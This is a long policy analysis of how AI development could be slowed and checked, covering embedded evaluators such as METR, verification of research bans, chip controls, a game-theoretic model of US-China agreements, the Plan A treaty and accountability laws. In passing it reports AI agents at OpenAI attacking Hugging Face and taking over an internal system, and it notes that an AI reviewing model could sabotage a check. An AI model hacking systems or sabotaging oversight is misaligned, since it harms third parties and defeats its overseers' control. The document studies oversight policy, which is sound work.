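METR's work at Anthropic shows what inside access adds. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the company's February report on the risk that AI would automate research. The reviewers noticed that Anthropic had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a "no", and thought the report's evidence was too weak to support its conclusion. They still agreed with the conclusion because of other evidence that had appeared since. From August to October, METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working inside the company. According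 to Bot Mutiny, they interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. This let METR estimate for itself how fast Anthropic was progressing, which it could not have done from a report.

The public saw much less. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that Anthropic cannot veto the evaluators' conclusions but can require them to remove sensitive details. In November, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other AI developers. METR was allowed to disclose the removal. Ajeya Cotra, a METR employee who had not worked on the assessment, wrote about the published version in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). Cotra could repeat METR's conclusion that AI was probably the main reason for the continuing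 speed-up, but could not give METR's reasons, because Anthropic had removed them.

Outsiders therefore have to trust METR where they would otherwise have to trust Anthropic. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that they should not, because METR has too few staff, is too close to Anthropic and has no authority that the company cannot take away. METR has disclosed that some of its employees have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those people. Gyges compares this to financial auditing, where an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally have to withdraw.

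His point about staff is reasonable, since six people cannot follow every important decision at a company with more than 5,500 employees on LinkedIn. Money could fix this, since a billion dollars over five years would pay for 500 evaluators at $400,000 a year, the salary Karpf quotes for entry-level jobs at Anthropic. But evaluators funded by Anthropic would not be independent of it. METR took no payment for its autumn assessment, only free use of Anthropic's models. A levy on all frontier companies, distributed by a public body, could pay for more evaluators without letting any company choose whom to fund.

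On independence, Gyges is less persuasive, because a captured evaluator would probably not have criticised Anthropic's August risk report as harshly as METR did.

His objection about authority is the strongest. Banks have to admit the supervisors Amodei takes as his model, as Karpf also pointed out. The owners of American nuclear power plants also have to admit government inspectors, who have been stationed there full-time since 1978. But Anthropic could end METR's access just when METR found something serious. Only a law could prevent this, and Amodei's November outline for legislation includes embedded evaluators.

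A law would also need to specify what evaluators should check. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) suggests that companies state their safety claims and evaluators try to confirm or disprove each one. This would suit pacing well, because someone with access to a company's records could disprove a claim such as "No researcher used the new model before 15 March."

Inside access also creates a security risk, because thieves want the secrets that evaluators hold. In August, METR (2026) disclosed that attackers had stolen a key to publicly available models in March and, in May, had searched its systems for weaknesses. METR believes the attackers obtained no sensitive information, but it treated both incidents as near misses and spent more on security.

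### Limits on research itself

The hardest rule to check is a ban on certain kinds of research, such as the one in MIRI's draft treaty, because a researcher can have a forbidden idea without using any chips. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) lists 28 methods that could help check such a ban, but does not decide which research a government should ban.

Inspectors can learn something about research by monitoring compute, because researchers have to test their ideas, but the tests can be small. A study of the new methods behind two well-known models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, found that researchers had developed about half of the methods with fewer than eight H100s. Eight is half the number that the draft treaty would let anyone connect without declaring them. Scher knows of no way to find every group of chips this small.

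Large experiments are easier to detect than small ones, and researchers need them because many ideas that work on a small scale fail on a large one. Scher therefore thinks it is very valuable to review the code of large training runs for methods that nobody knew before the ban. Someone might still find a better method in secret, but using it on a monitored cluster would risk detection.

Inspectors can also monitor the people who have the skills to advance frontier AI. Scher estimates that there are tens of thousands of them, or perhaps only thousands. Governments could set up protected channels for whistleblowers almost immediately, and could pay for information. The US Securities and Exchange Commission gives financial whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Another cheap method is to have at least five employees from different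 divisions regularly sign statements that no forbidden research is under way, though Scher thinks a highly competent cheater could get around this.

More intrusive methods include monitoring software on researchers' work devices, and secure offices where they cannot bring their phones. Many companies already monitor their employees' computers, but letting outside inspectors oversee the monitoring would be new.

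As AI does more of the research, inspectors would learn less from watching people and would also have to know what AI models are working on. Companies already scan conversations with their models for misuse, and could easily scan for AI research too. Proving to an inspector that the scan covers every relevant chip would be much harder. Monitoring AI raises fewer legal and moral objections than monitoring people. But secret data centres, which Scher considers the most difficult problem of all, become more dangerous once they no longer need human experts. This is a reason to have a system of checks working before AI can do research alone.

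These checks threaten privacy and trade secrets. A full review of a company's code would expose its most valuable methods, and a scan of conversations would cover customers who have nothing to do with AI research. Scher suggests that software could do the reviewing and tell inspectors only about possible violations. Inspectors would then have to trust the software, but someone might fool it, and if it is an AI model, it might sabotage the check. Scher also warns that governments could misuse these tools for political repression or to suppress legitimate research. Whistleblower channels carry little risk of these harms, so they are the best place to start. Monitoring tens of thousands of researchers at work is much harder to justify, particularly while there is no agreement on which ideas to ban.

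### Controls built into chips

An alternative is to make the chips enforce the limit. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Compute Pause Button", a set of controls that would stop training runs above a chosen size.

| Control | How it would work | Time to develop, as estimated in 2025 | Weakness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Offline licensing | A chip does a set amount of computing, then slows or stops until its owner gets a new licence | Within a year | Skilled attackers could tamper with it |
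| Fixed sets | Equipment limits how many chips can work closely together | Less than a year | Training across scattered chips keeps improving |
| Tamper-proof caps | A second processor, sealed in with the chip, counts operations and stops the run at the limit | Several years | Needs new or modified chips |
| Model locking | Chips encrypt a model's weights, and an outside body holds the key needed to use them elsewhere | 1 to 5 years | Does not stop misuse by the developer |

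These are still designs, although some parts exist. Intel already sells processors with features that it can switch on after the sale, and offline licensing would use a similar method. In June 2026 Scher still listed verifying how chips are used among the methods that need significant research. Fixed sets may already be becoming less useful, because Google DeepMind researchers have trained models across separate groups of chips with about a hundredth of the usual data traffic between the groups.

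These controls could stop a violation before it happened, whereas an audit can only find it later. But counting operations does not reveal their purpose. A sealed processor could enforce a cap on the size of a training run, but by itself it could not distinguish safety research from capabilities research, so it would be little help with a cap on research compute. It would also be hard to use it to enforce a waiting period, when a company may run a new model for its customers but not for its own researchers.

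*A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes a design that would not require new chips. Devices on the network would record the data passing between a company's servers. A secure computer that both the company and the inspector had checked would repeat some of the work to confirm the company's account of it. This computer would release only a report in an agreed format. If this worked, it would protect trade secrets better than a human auditor could.

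Some parts of the pause button need no new technology. Al Ramiah and colleagues also propose a worldwide registry of who makes, buys and holds advanced chips, and a duty for cloud companies to check the identity of large customers. A registry would help with the problem audits handle worst, because a regulator could compare the chips a company had bought with those it had declared. Chip makers could start recording new sales immediately, but someone would still have to trace the chips they have already sold.

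## Rival countries and the time left to respond to a breach

A government can send inspectors into its own country's AI companies, but it needs a rival country's permission to inspect companies there. This leads to the most common objection to slowing AI in the United States, which is that China will take the lead if American companies slow down and Chinese ones do not. Axios reported in July that American AI companies and policymakers fear this. According to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, the Trump administration has made a similar argument against international AI governance.

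Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* suggests that technology leaders, investors and foundations helped persuade the Biden administration that it was in an AI race. Even if they did, that does not show they were wrong. A better reply is that if the leading American companies stopped, Chinese developers would have less to copy, since they can read American research and train their own models on American models' answers.

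The American lead is short. Gan uses the AI Futures Project's estimate of four to eight months. The best downloadable models, many of them Chinese, were about six to eight months behind the leading closed models in September 2026. These comparisons leave out unreleased models, so the true gap could be larger or smaller.

### How long a rival needs to catch up

In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan models a leader and a follower. Each month the follower advances by

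*a* + *δ* × *G*

where *a* is progress from its own research, *G* is the gap in capability, and *δ* is the fraction of the gap that it closes by copying. If the leader halts, the gap shrinks and there is less and less to copy. With *a* and *δ* constant, the follower catches up after

*T* = (1/*δ*) × ln(1 + *δG*/*a*)

months. Suppose the follower has been keeping pace, six months behind. If all its progress comes from its own research, it catches up in six months. If 80% comes from copying, it needs about 12.

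Gan calculated the 81% share by working backwards from the 12 months, which is the AI Futures Project's judgement, and did not measure how much China copies. If Chinese companies depend less on copying than the 81% implies, a halt would use up the American lead sooner.

A leader that slows down without stopping can stay ahead if it advances at least as fast as the follower does through its own research. With Gan's inputs, the leader would need to spend 0.86% of its compute on capabilities research, compared with 50% at full speed. Larsen and Dean's proposed cap of 15% is far above that minimum. But the same formula gives a minimum of 25% if the follower can keep pace without copying, so a 15% cap would eventually let that follower overtake the leader.

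### When slowing alone raises the risk

Gan also estimates the chance that either country causes a catastrophe while the follower races at full speed. The estimate depends heavily on what happens when the first country reaches AI that surpasses human experts in every field. Gan's main results assume that reaching this level ends the danger everywhere, for example because the first country can then prevent accidents in the other.

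| Policy in the leading country | Chance of catastrophe if the first arrival ends the danger | Chance if each country stays dangerous until it arrives |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Full speed | 80% | 99% |
| A 12-month halt, with the freed compute going to safety research | 29% | 94% |
| 5% of compute for capabilities research and 25% for safety | 41% | 86% |
| AI research may use only older models | 87% | 97% |
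| A ceiling on monthly risk | 97% | 99% |

The last two policies lower the leader's own risk from 75% to 68% and 65% when Gan leaves the follower out, but they raise the world's risk when the follower is racing. They slow the leader late in development, when models are most dangerous, so the follower has time to catch up and run equally dangerous models with less safety research behind them.

This is a serious problem for a ceiling on monthly risk if only one country adopts it. It is less clear that it is a serious problem for Amodei's waiting period, because Gan tested only one setting of each rule and a wait of 60 to 90 days may delay the leader too little to matter.

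The right-hand column shows a bigger problem for anyone who wants to slow down alone. If the follower stays dangerous after the leader has finished, a year's halt lowers the risk only from 99% to 94%. If the follower adopted half of the leader's safety progress, the same halt would leave a risk of 47%. That is a good reason to require companies to publish safety research, as the AI Futures Project proposed in August.

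### Why an agreement weakens with time

If both countries halt, neither gains on the other. A joint halt of one year hardly changes Gan's result, with a 27% chance of catastrophe compared with 29% when the leader halts alone. But the leader loses its lead if it halts alone for more than 12 months, while two countries halting together can continue. The chance of catastrophe then falls to 7% after two years and 2.3% after three, provided that the first arrival ends the danger.

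The response window is the time a country has to act after a rival secretly breaks an agreement. Gan measures it by how long the follower would need to catch up with the halted leader. Companies keep adding chips during the halt, so a follower that cheats later starts with the same models but more compute. A follower would need 12 months to catch up if it cheated at the start of the halt, 8.6 months if it cheated after a year, and 5.7 months if it cheated after two years. The leader therefore loses about half its time to respond over two years, even though the gap in capability stays the same.

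Gan then asks whether both countries would still choose to sign and comply. Each gets 2.5 points if both comply, 3.2 if it cheats and the other does not respond, and 1 in an open race. If inspectors catch the cheating in time, the other country restarts development and both get 1. With a probability *q* of that happening, cheating does not pay as long as

3.2 × (1 − *q*) + 1 × *q* ≤ 2.5

which means that *q* must be at least 32%. A shorter response window requires more intensive inspections to reach 32%. But inspections cost money, and neither country will spend more than the 1.5 points it gains by avoiding a race. At Gan's assumed price, the agreement stops being worthwhile when the window falls below 6.9 months, which happens in month 18.9.

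| Change to Gan's inputs | Last month in which the agreement holds |
| --- | --- |
| None | 18.9 |
| The follower verifiably matches the leader's safety research | 25.5 |
| Inspections cost half as much | 31.8 |
| Inspections cost twice as much | It never holds |
| A country needs one month to restart after a finding | 14.8 |
| A country needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months instead of six | 10.9 |
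| The follower has as much compute as the leader and does not copy | It never holds |

Matched safety research helps because it makes complying more valuable. If inspections cost half as much, the agreement lasts nearly as long as Gan's model can test, which is 31.8 months. A country that began cheating after that could not catch up before the planned 36-month halt ended.

An agreement that "holds" in this sense is not very secure. With a 32% chance of detection, a country that cheated would get away with it 68% of the time. To reduce that to 10%, the two countries would need about three and a half times the most intensive inspections they are willing to pay for, even at the start.

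Gan calls the inputs illustrative and says that some of the values behind the points have no evidence to guide them. The dates also depend on the assumption that overtaking the halted leader is a decisive victory. In Gan's scenario, a follower that cheats from the first day overtakes the leader, but the leader restarts on schedule in month 36 and still reaches the final milestone first.

The points also assume a less dangerous race than the one in Gan's scenario. If a race carries an 80% chance of catastrophe, the leader would rather let the cheater win than race, so its threat to restart is not believable at first. The agreement then holds only from month 6.1 to month 10.4, so the exact dates are of little use to a negotiator. The shrinking window is a more reliable result because it mainly requires compute to keep growing during the halt.

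### Setting the limit by breakout time

The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran limited the country's uranium enrichment so that it would need at least a year to produce enough material for a bomb. Arms-control specialists call this period the breakout time. Countries could limit AI in the same way, by permitting only models that would leave a skilled, well-funded team several years away from a dangerous capability. If they aimed for three years and their estimate was three times too high, they would still have one year to respond.

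This approach starts from the time other countries need to respond. But breakout time is harder to estimate for AI than for uranium. Each kilogram of enriched uranium takes about the same work as the last, while better models speed up work on their successors, so the last stage of development may be the fastest. The permitted level would have to be well below the dangerous one. If today's best models are already less than three years from the dangerous level, countries would have to delete some of them, which is much harder to agree on than a freeze. They could not recall models that people have already downloaded.

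The limit would also have to become stricter over time. Gan's result implies that a fixed limit on capability gives less breakout time every year unless countries also stop adding compute. A new training method would shorten it too. Countries could respond by allowing fewer chips or weaker models. For the same reason, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) would restrict chips and research as well as training runs.

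### Plan A

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* is a detailed example of what a treaty might contain. It describes a fictional future in which governments adopt Plan A, the group's preferred policy. Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026) introduced the scenario in July as a recommendation, not a prediction. In it, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030 without the agreement.

| Part of the treaty | Plan A |
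| --- | --- |
| Parties | The United States and China, then other countries in return for a share of the benefits |
| Start | 2029, with a temporary stop to new training runs |
| Limits | Training only in audited data centres, under a ceiling on capability that rises at the same rate in both countries |
| Inspections | Each side declares its compute, and inspectors count chips and audit data centres. All AI research is public. |
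| Pause | From 2035, when models reach the level of top human experts |
| Restart | 2040, if researchers have learned to make superintelligence safe |
| If the agreement collapses | Each side's data centres are placed so that it would destroy them before its rival could seize them |

Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a blog post by a contributor to the plan, explains why China might sign. China shares some of the fears about AI, and because it is behind, an enforced tie would improve its position. The two countries would jointly control the supply of new chips and trace existing ones through sales records. The AI Futures Project expects them to find 98.5% of existing chips, and estimates that a secret project using the other 1.5% would need more than ten years to gain a decisive advantage.

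Gan's paper presents Plan A as an agreement that must pass the paper's test, which looks hard to do. Plan A's five-year pause is longer than any of the periods in Gan's table. Public research would also let other countries catch up, and equal countries have less time to respond to a breach. For example, if a 12-month lead were decisive, Gan's agreement between equal countries would hold only until month 12.4.

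Plan A partly addresses this. A country would have to expel the inspectors before it could use the compute in audited data centres for a secret project, and everyone would notice. But it would then have a huge stock of chips that it could use without inspection. To counter this danger, the scenario places China's new data centres in Canada and America's in Mongolia. If the agreement collapsed, American forces would move in on the Chinese centres, and China would destroy its chips to keep America from taking them. In Mongolia, Chinese forces would move in and America would destroy its chips. This would work only if both governments were willing to build their most valuable industry within easy reach of a rival's army.

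Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, objects that the plan assumes the political change it depends on. Inspectors can show each country what the other is doing, but this does not settle how much power each should have. Friedman reports that the plan's writers individually give it a 3% to 15% chance of happening, and estimate a roughly 48% chance that the agreement would collapse or be seriously impaired within ten years. If that risk is constant from year to year, the agreement has about an even chance of surviving intact from 2029 to 2040.

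These odds are a reason to prepare for a collapse, but they do not show that the plan is worse than the alternatives. The AI Futures Project wants to raise the ceiling during the agreement partly because it expects treaties not to last. A country that expected a treaty to last would have more reason to prefer the much longer halt in MIRI's draft.

### A treaty first or a start at home

People who want an agreement before any halt think that one company or country stopping alone would achieve little. According to an analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai, the pause Anthropic discusses would require leading developers in several countries to stop together, under effective verification, with both the United States and China taking part.

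Such an agreement could not start smoothly today because the technical tools for checking what chips are doing are not ready, as David (in Somerville) (2026) points out in *Recent work on AI workload verification*. For now, a treaty to stop training would probably require countries to shut down data centres and rely on inspectors and satellites. Astral Codex Ten estimates that the tools Plan A needs would take one to two years to develop.

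The AI Futures Project would use that time to slow down at home. Larsen and Dean want to use the year gained by their cap to reach a treaty. Lifland wants an immediate pause, partly to show China that the United States is serious.

Gan's figures give this order some support, because halting alone for 12 months is nearly as good as halting jointly when the first arrival ends the danger. But if China would sign a treaty because it is behind, a full halt weakens its reason to sign each month as it catches up. After a year the two countries would be level, and without a treaty the United States would have to restart from there. A cap on research is safer in this respect because the lead shrinks more slowly.

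Amodei rejects a pause partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". If Gan's inputs are right, a halt of less than a year would not let them do so, and Amodei's reason applies better to long pauses than to short ones. It would apply to short pauses too if Chinese companies could keep up without copying American models. The United States could learn more about whether they can by watching how fast Chinese models improve when American companies delay releases or block rivals from training on their models' answers.

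### What governments have agreed

Governments have so far agreed to hold talks and have accepted some general principles. In November 2024 the United States and China reached an agreement on the use of AI in nuclear command and control. Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) suggests using it as a basis for talks on other military uses. The United Nations held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva in July 2026. Brookings (2026) reports that China also wants to build alternative international institutions for AI.

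Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) urged the two governments to discuss pacing in September. After a summit that month, the United States announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for AI incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026).

Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) reports that Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details. China's account said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026)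 reports that no written statement from the talks included that agreement.

On 30 November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for an international agreement that humans must always keep control of AI. Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact", which the Prime Minister's Office says would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses.

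The incident channel helps most with responding to a rival that cheats. A government can use it to ask about suspicious activity at once, which matters because in Gan's model a one-month delay in responding ends the agreement about four months earlier. Britain's compact could help with checking compliance if the independent checks extend to models that companies use only in-house. Neither the channel nor the compact limits anything yet, or sets a date or condition for a slowdown to start.

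Both countries could endorse "human control" and keep racing, because a company could say that its automated research was under human control as long as an employee had the power to stop it. To limit AI development, the two governments would have to agree on something that inspectors can observe, such as the share of compute used for capabilities research or the age of the models that do the research.

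Rival governments would also need people with the authority to judge a suspected breach. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* finds that no American institution is clearly in charge of evaluating frontier models or of negotiating with China about their risks, and that China has no evaluator with clear authority either. Until each government puts an institution in charge, a warning sent through the incident channel could pass between ministries for much of the response window.

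## Who answers for a breach

When inspectors find that a company has broken a limit, someone has to be able to hold it accountable. Most current arrangements get companies to disclose what happened, but few let an outsider punish them, and even fewer let an outsider stop a model.

### What accountability means

In 2007 the political scientist Mark Bovens defined accountability as a relationship in which an actor has to explain and justify its conduct to a forum. The forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Applying this definition to a slowdown requires naming the actor and the forum, and saying what the forum can do if the actor's answer is bad.

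People often use three other words as if they meant the same thing.

- **Transparency** means making information available. OpenAI published a report on the Hugging Face attack, but its readers could not make the company answer a question.
- **Responsibility** means having the duty or the power to prevent something. OpenAI's security staff had it in July, whether or not anyone ever questions them.
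- **Liability** is a legal duty to pay for a harm. It is one possible consequence, and an insurer may pay without any executive having to explain a decision.

Suppose a company has to wait 60 days before its researchers use a new model, and a manager lets them use it on day 20. If the company mentions this in its next public report, it has been transparent. It is accountable if its head of research must explain the lapse to a regulator who can demand the logs and then fine the company or restart the 60 days.

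### Reporting duties and penalties

Three laws now require developers of frontier models to report serious incidents, though New York's RAISE Act does not take effect until January.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, amended RAISE Act | EU AI Act |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Deadline for reporting | 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the Code of Practice, depending on the harm |
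| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services; for imminent danger, an authority such as the police | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The European Commission's AI Office |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Who enforces it | State attorney general | State attorney general | European Commission, with power to fine since August 2026 |
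| Power to halt a model | None | None | The Commission can have a model withdrawn from the EU market |

The penalties differ much more than the deadlines. California's apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. A $1 million penalty is 0.2% of revenue for a company just above that threshold and 0.002% for a hypothetical company with revenue of $50 billion, which could face a European penalty of up to $1.5 billion. A Californian court could add up several violations, but it would need a great many to reach that sum.

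SB 53 gives some legal force to companies' own promises. A large developer must publish a safety framework, and the attorney general can seek a penalty if the developer doesn't follow it. A company that promised to pause at some threshold and then carried on could therefore be in breach. But it can change the promise first, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

A reporting deadline only helps if the law covers the incident. OpenAI told the Australian agency about the Medicare breach 29 days after its own security team had documented it, later than either state's deadline would allow. But probably neither deadline would have applied, because the states' definitions mostly exclude break-ins that injure nobody. The reports also go to the state, so the deadlines don't determine when the victim finds out.

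Neither American law lets an official stop a model. The bill that New York's legislature passed in 2025 would have prohibited a developer from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Later amendments removed the prohibition and cut the penalties. The European Commission can order a company to withdraw a model from the European market and fine it for refusing. But the EU AI Act largely exempts research and testing before a model goes on sale, which are much of what pacing is meant to slow.

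### The White House Accord

President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers:

1. The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and makes sure they don't hack other systems.
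2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and sees that the company acts.

The accord had no dates until December. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists the new deadlines. By 31 December each company is to form the internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. Minimum standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027. Stan also points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The commitment on the board committee is weaker than the others. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House as saying that the companies "will aim to" have the committee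 meet by the end of January.

By Bovens's definition, the accord creates accountability inside each company. Managers answer to a board committee, and a board can dismiss a chief executive. Such accountability is worth having, particularly at OpenAI, where the leaders who handled the July incident did not know about the message board that some of their staff had seen in May.

A company faces very little outside accountability for a breach. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the White House announced no means of enforcement. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the companies' "self-policing". A company that missed the December deadline would be embarrassed and might annoy the president, but it would face no penalty and could keep training.

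Wheeler (2026), in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*, objects that companies can still define the scope and scale of their own oversight. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, views the accord more favourably, as a step towards a standard for self-regulation, though one that leaves other questions open. Wheeler's objection matters more for a slowdown, because an auditor hired to check only cybersecurity controls could give a company a clean report while its researchers ignored a waiting period.

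Two changes that need no new law would help. The companies could publish their auditors' conclusions, as listed companies do with their financial auditors' opinions. The Federal Trade Commission, which can act against companies that deceive consumers, could announce that it will treat a false claim of compliance as deception. Duball notes that Trump left the commission out when he listed the agencies that would deal with misuse of AI.

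### How independent the outsiders are

Outside auditors can hold a company to account only if they can examine what matters and employees can talk to them freely. Two episodes at OpenAI test this.

The first is the investigation of the Hugging Face attack, whose terms Wijk and colleagues set out in unusual detail. OpenAI chose the dates in scope and agreed to seven questions. Six resembled questions that METR had proposed for investigations of this kind, and OpenAI asked for the seventh, about whether the test itself had contributed to the behaviour. The investigators could describe the scope and terms of their work, but OpenAI could remove any other non-public information. It limited them to 30 direct excerpts from the agents' reasoning, although their private report contained more than 100.

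They could not run the main model involved in the attack, which OpenAI had also barred its own researchers from using. They could ask OpenAI for data but could not search its systems themselves. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, which it valued at about $400,000.

OpenAI was also more open than these terms suggest. It first planned a two-day site visit, then invited the investigators back twice and gave them much more data when they complained of gaps. Nine of its researchers spoke to them at some length. Wijk and colleagues state that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions.

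The more serious limit is that all seven questions concern the agents and the test, and none covers whether OpenAI's managers acted reasonably when they let testing resume on 7 July. The parties explicitly excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation and its planned repairs. The investigation was therefore good for transparency about how the models behaved, but it didn't hold the company to account. Wijk and colleagues also admit that their worry about discouraging other companies from inviting outsiders in affected some of their judgement calls in drafting and redaction, though they stand by their conclusions. An investigator with a legal right to enter would not have had this worry.

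The second episode began about a month after that report. OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, and the two sides disagree about why. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) gives both accounts.

OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It called this a breach of trust and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It did not give details.

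Korbak said OpenAI told him he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI models' reasoning open to monitoring, and according to the researchers' letter, he removed sensitive details before sharing material. Balesni believes OpenAI fired the three researchers for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. The three also fear that OpenAI's statements about the dismissals have made former colleagues afraid to disagree openly. Bot Mutiny's *Fired OpenAI Safety Researchers Deny Wrongdoing* (2026) reports that the letter went to three of OpenAI's own oversight groups, including its Safety and Security Committee.

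Outsiders can't tell which account is right without seeing what the three shared and what the rules allowed. Companies have secrets to protect, and thieves have already targeted METR for them. But the dispute is damaging whichever account is right, because employees who don't know what they may tell an evaluator will say less. A company can then keep its promise of access while the evaluator learns little.

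The law gives such employees limited help. SB 53 protects safety staff who warn the attorney general, a federal authority or someone inside the company with power over the matter about a serious danger. It does not list private evaluators such as METR. Adding approved evaluators, with written rules about what staff may share, would remove much of the uncertainty. A public body could also hear such disputes in private, since OpenAI's own committees are part of the company whose decision the researchers are contesting.

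### A government power to block a model

Amodei's November essay proposes a stronger remedy. In the passage that Lifland quotes, Amodei wants the government to be able to block internal training and use, as well as commercial releases, when they pose "an unacceptable risk to the public". He wants a defined administrative process to prevent "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls". His June proposal would have let the government block only deployment, so adding training and internal use is a large change.

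The case for the power is that a fine comes after the breach, and a company that expects to gain billions by building the next model first may decide to pay it. The company also weighs its own profits against a risk that falls mostly on other people. Lifland expects many problems with the power but supports it because he thinks it is better than trusting companies to judge the risks of their own work.

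American aviation law shows what a process could look like. When the Federal Aviation Administration suspends an airline's certificate with immediate effect, the airline has 48 hours to ask the National Transportation Safety Board to lift the immediate effect, and the board must decide within five days. It must decide the full appeal within 60 days, and the airline can then go to court. An equivalent law for AI could bar officials from issuing the first order unless it identified the model, the harm, the condition that could lead to the harm and the evidence that would get the order lifted.

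The power could still be abused. An administration might hold back a critic's model and approve a friend's. Courts can overturn such an order, but American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so a company that wins its appeal after 60 days may already have lost its lead. Some companies would probably avoid criticizing the government for fear of such an order. Short deadlines reduce this danger, as would giving the decision to officials the president cannot easily dismiss. The accord's task force now answers to the president, and the director of national intelligence chairs it.

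Weak expertise is harder to fix. Aviation regulators have had decades of practice, yet the Federal Aviation Administration relied on Boeing's staff for much of the certification of the 737 MAX and grounded it only after two crashes killed 346 people. AI regulators would start with far less knowledge. Even after months of access, METR's reviewers could not settle whether Anthropic's models had crossed the company's threshold. Lifland thinks contested decisions are unavoidable until risk assessment improves.

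When neither side can prove its case, the burden of proof decides the outcome. The government will almost never block a model if it must prove the model dangerous, but it can block nearly any model if the company must prove it safe. A reasonable compromise would leave the burden with the government until something specific goes wrong, such as a failed test or a break-out, and then move it to the company for a limited time. That rule would have suited OpenAI's situation on 5 July, after its agents had taken over an internal system, but it would have worked only if OpenAI had also been required to report the takeover within hours.

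The government's record on secrecy is not encouraging. In June 2026 Trump ordered officials to write a framework for voluntary reviews of advanced models, which they finished by the August deadline. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reports that the White House would not say whether it would publish the framework, and Fortune's *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026) reports that it would stay private. Companies that had not attended the briefing might therefore have to decide whether to join without having read it. A voluntary scheme can perhaps survive this secrecy, but a company cannot comply with a binding standard it hasn't seen. The standard itself, each order and the type of harm can be made public, while a judge can read in private any evidence that has to stay secret, such as a working recipe for a weapon.

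The power is easiest to defend as a temporary order, issued after a known failure and reviewed quickly. A general power to decide which risks are acceptable would need better assessments than anyone can now produce.

### Courts and insurance

Courts could hold companies to account without any new agency. A person who sues for negligence generally has to show that the company owed them a duty of care, that it failed to meet that duty, and that this caused them a loss. These requirements are close to the engineers' five questions, so a court can deal with a well-named harm.

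Duball reports that Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology and the law firm Gerstein Harrow have filed a class action against OpenAI in San Francisco over the Hugging Face attack. They allege that OpenAI broke California's law on computer access and fraud, and argue that it cannot excuse itself by saying the agents acted autonomously. The event and the cause are well documented. The loss may be harder to show if the plaintiffs are ordinary users, because Hugging Face found no tampering with the public models and datasets they rely on.

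Plaintiffs in a lawsuit can get answers that the invited investigators could not, because they can demand documents and question executives under oath. This could matter here, since the New York Times, according to Duball, reported that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about cybersecurity months before the attack. A court in principle meets every part of Bovens's definition, but companies often settle before it passes judgement, as Character.AI and Google did with several families.

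The main weakness of liability is that a company cannot pay more than it has. Suppose, with invented figures, that a catastrophe would cost $10 trillion and the company responsible is worth $1 trillion. A safeguard that lowers the yearly chance of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points is worth $10 billion a year to society, but it saves the company only $1 billion a year in expected damages. If the safeguard costs $3 billion a year, a company that considers only its liability won't buy it. After human extinction, nobody could bring a claim at all.

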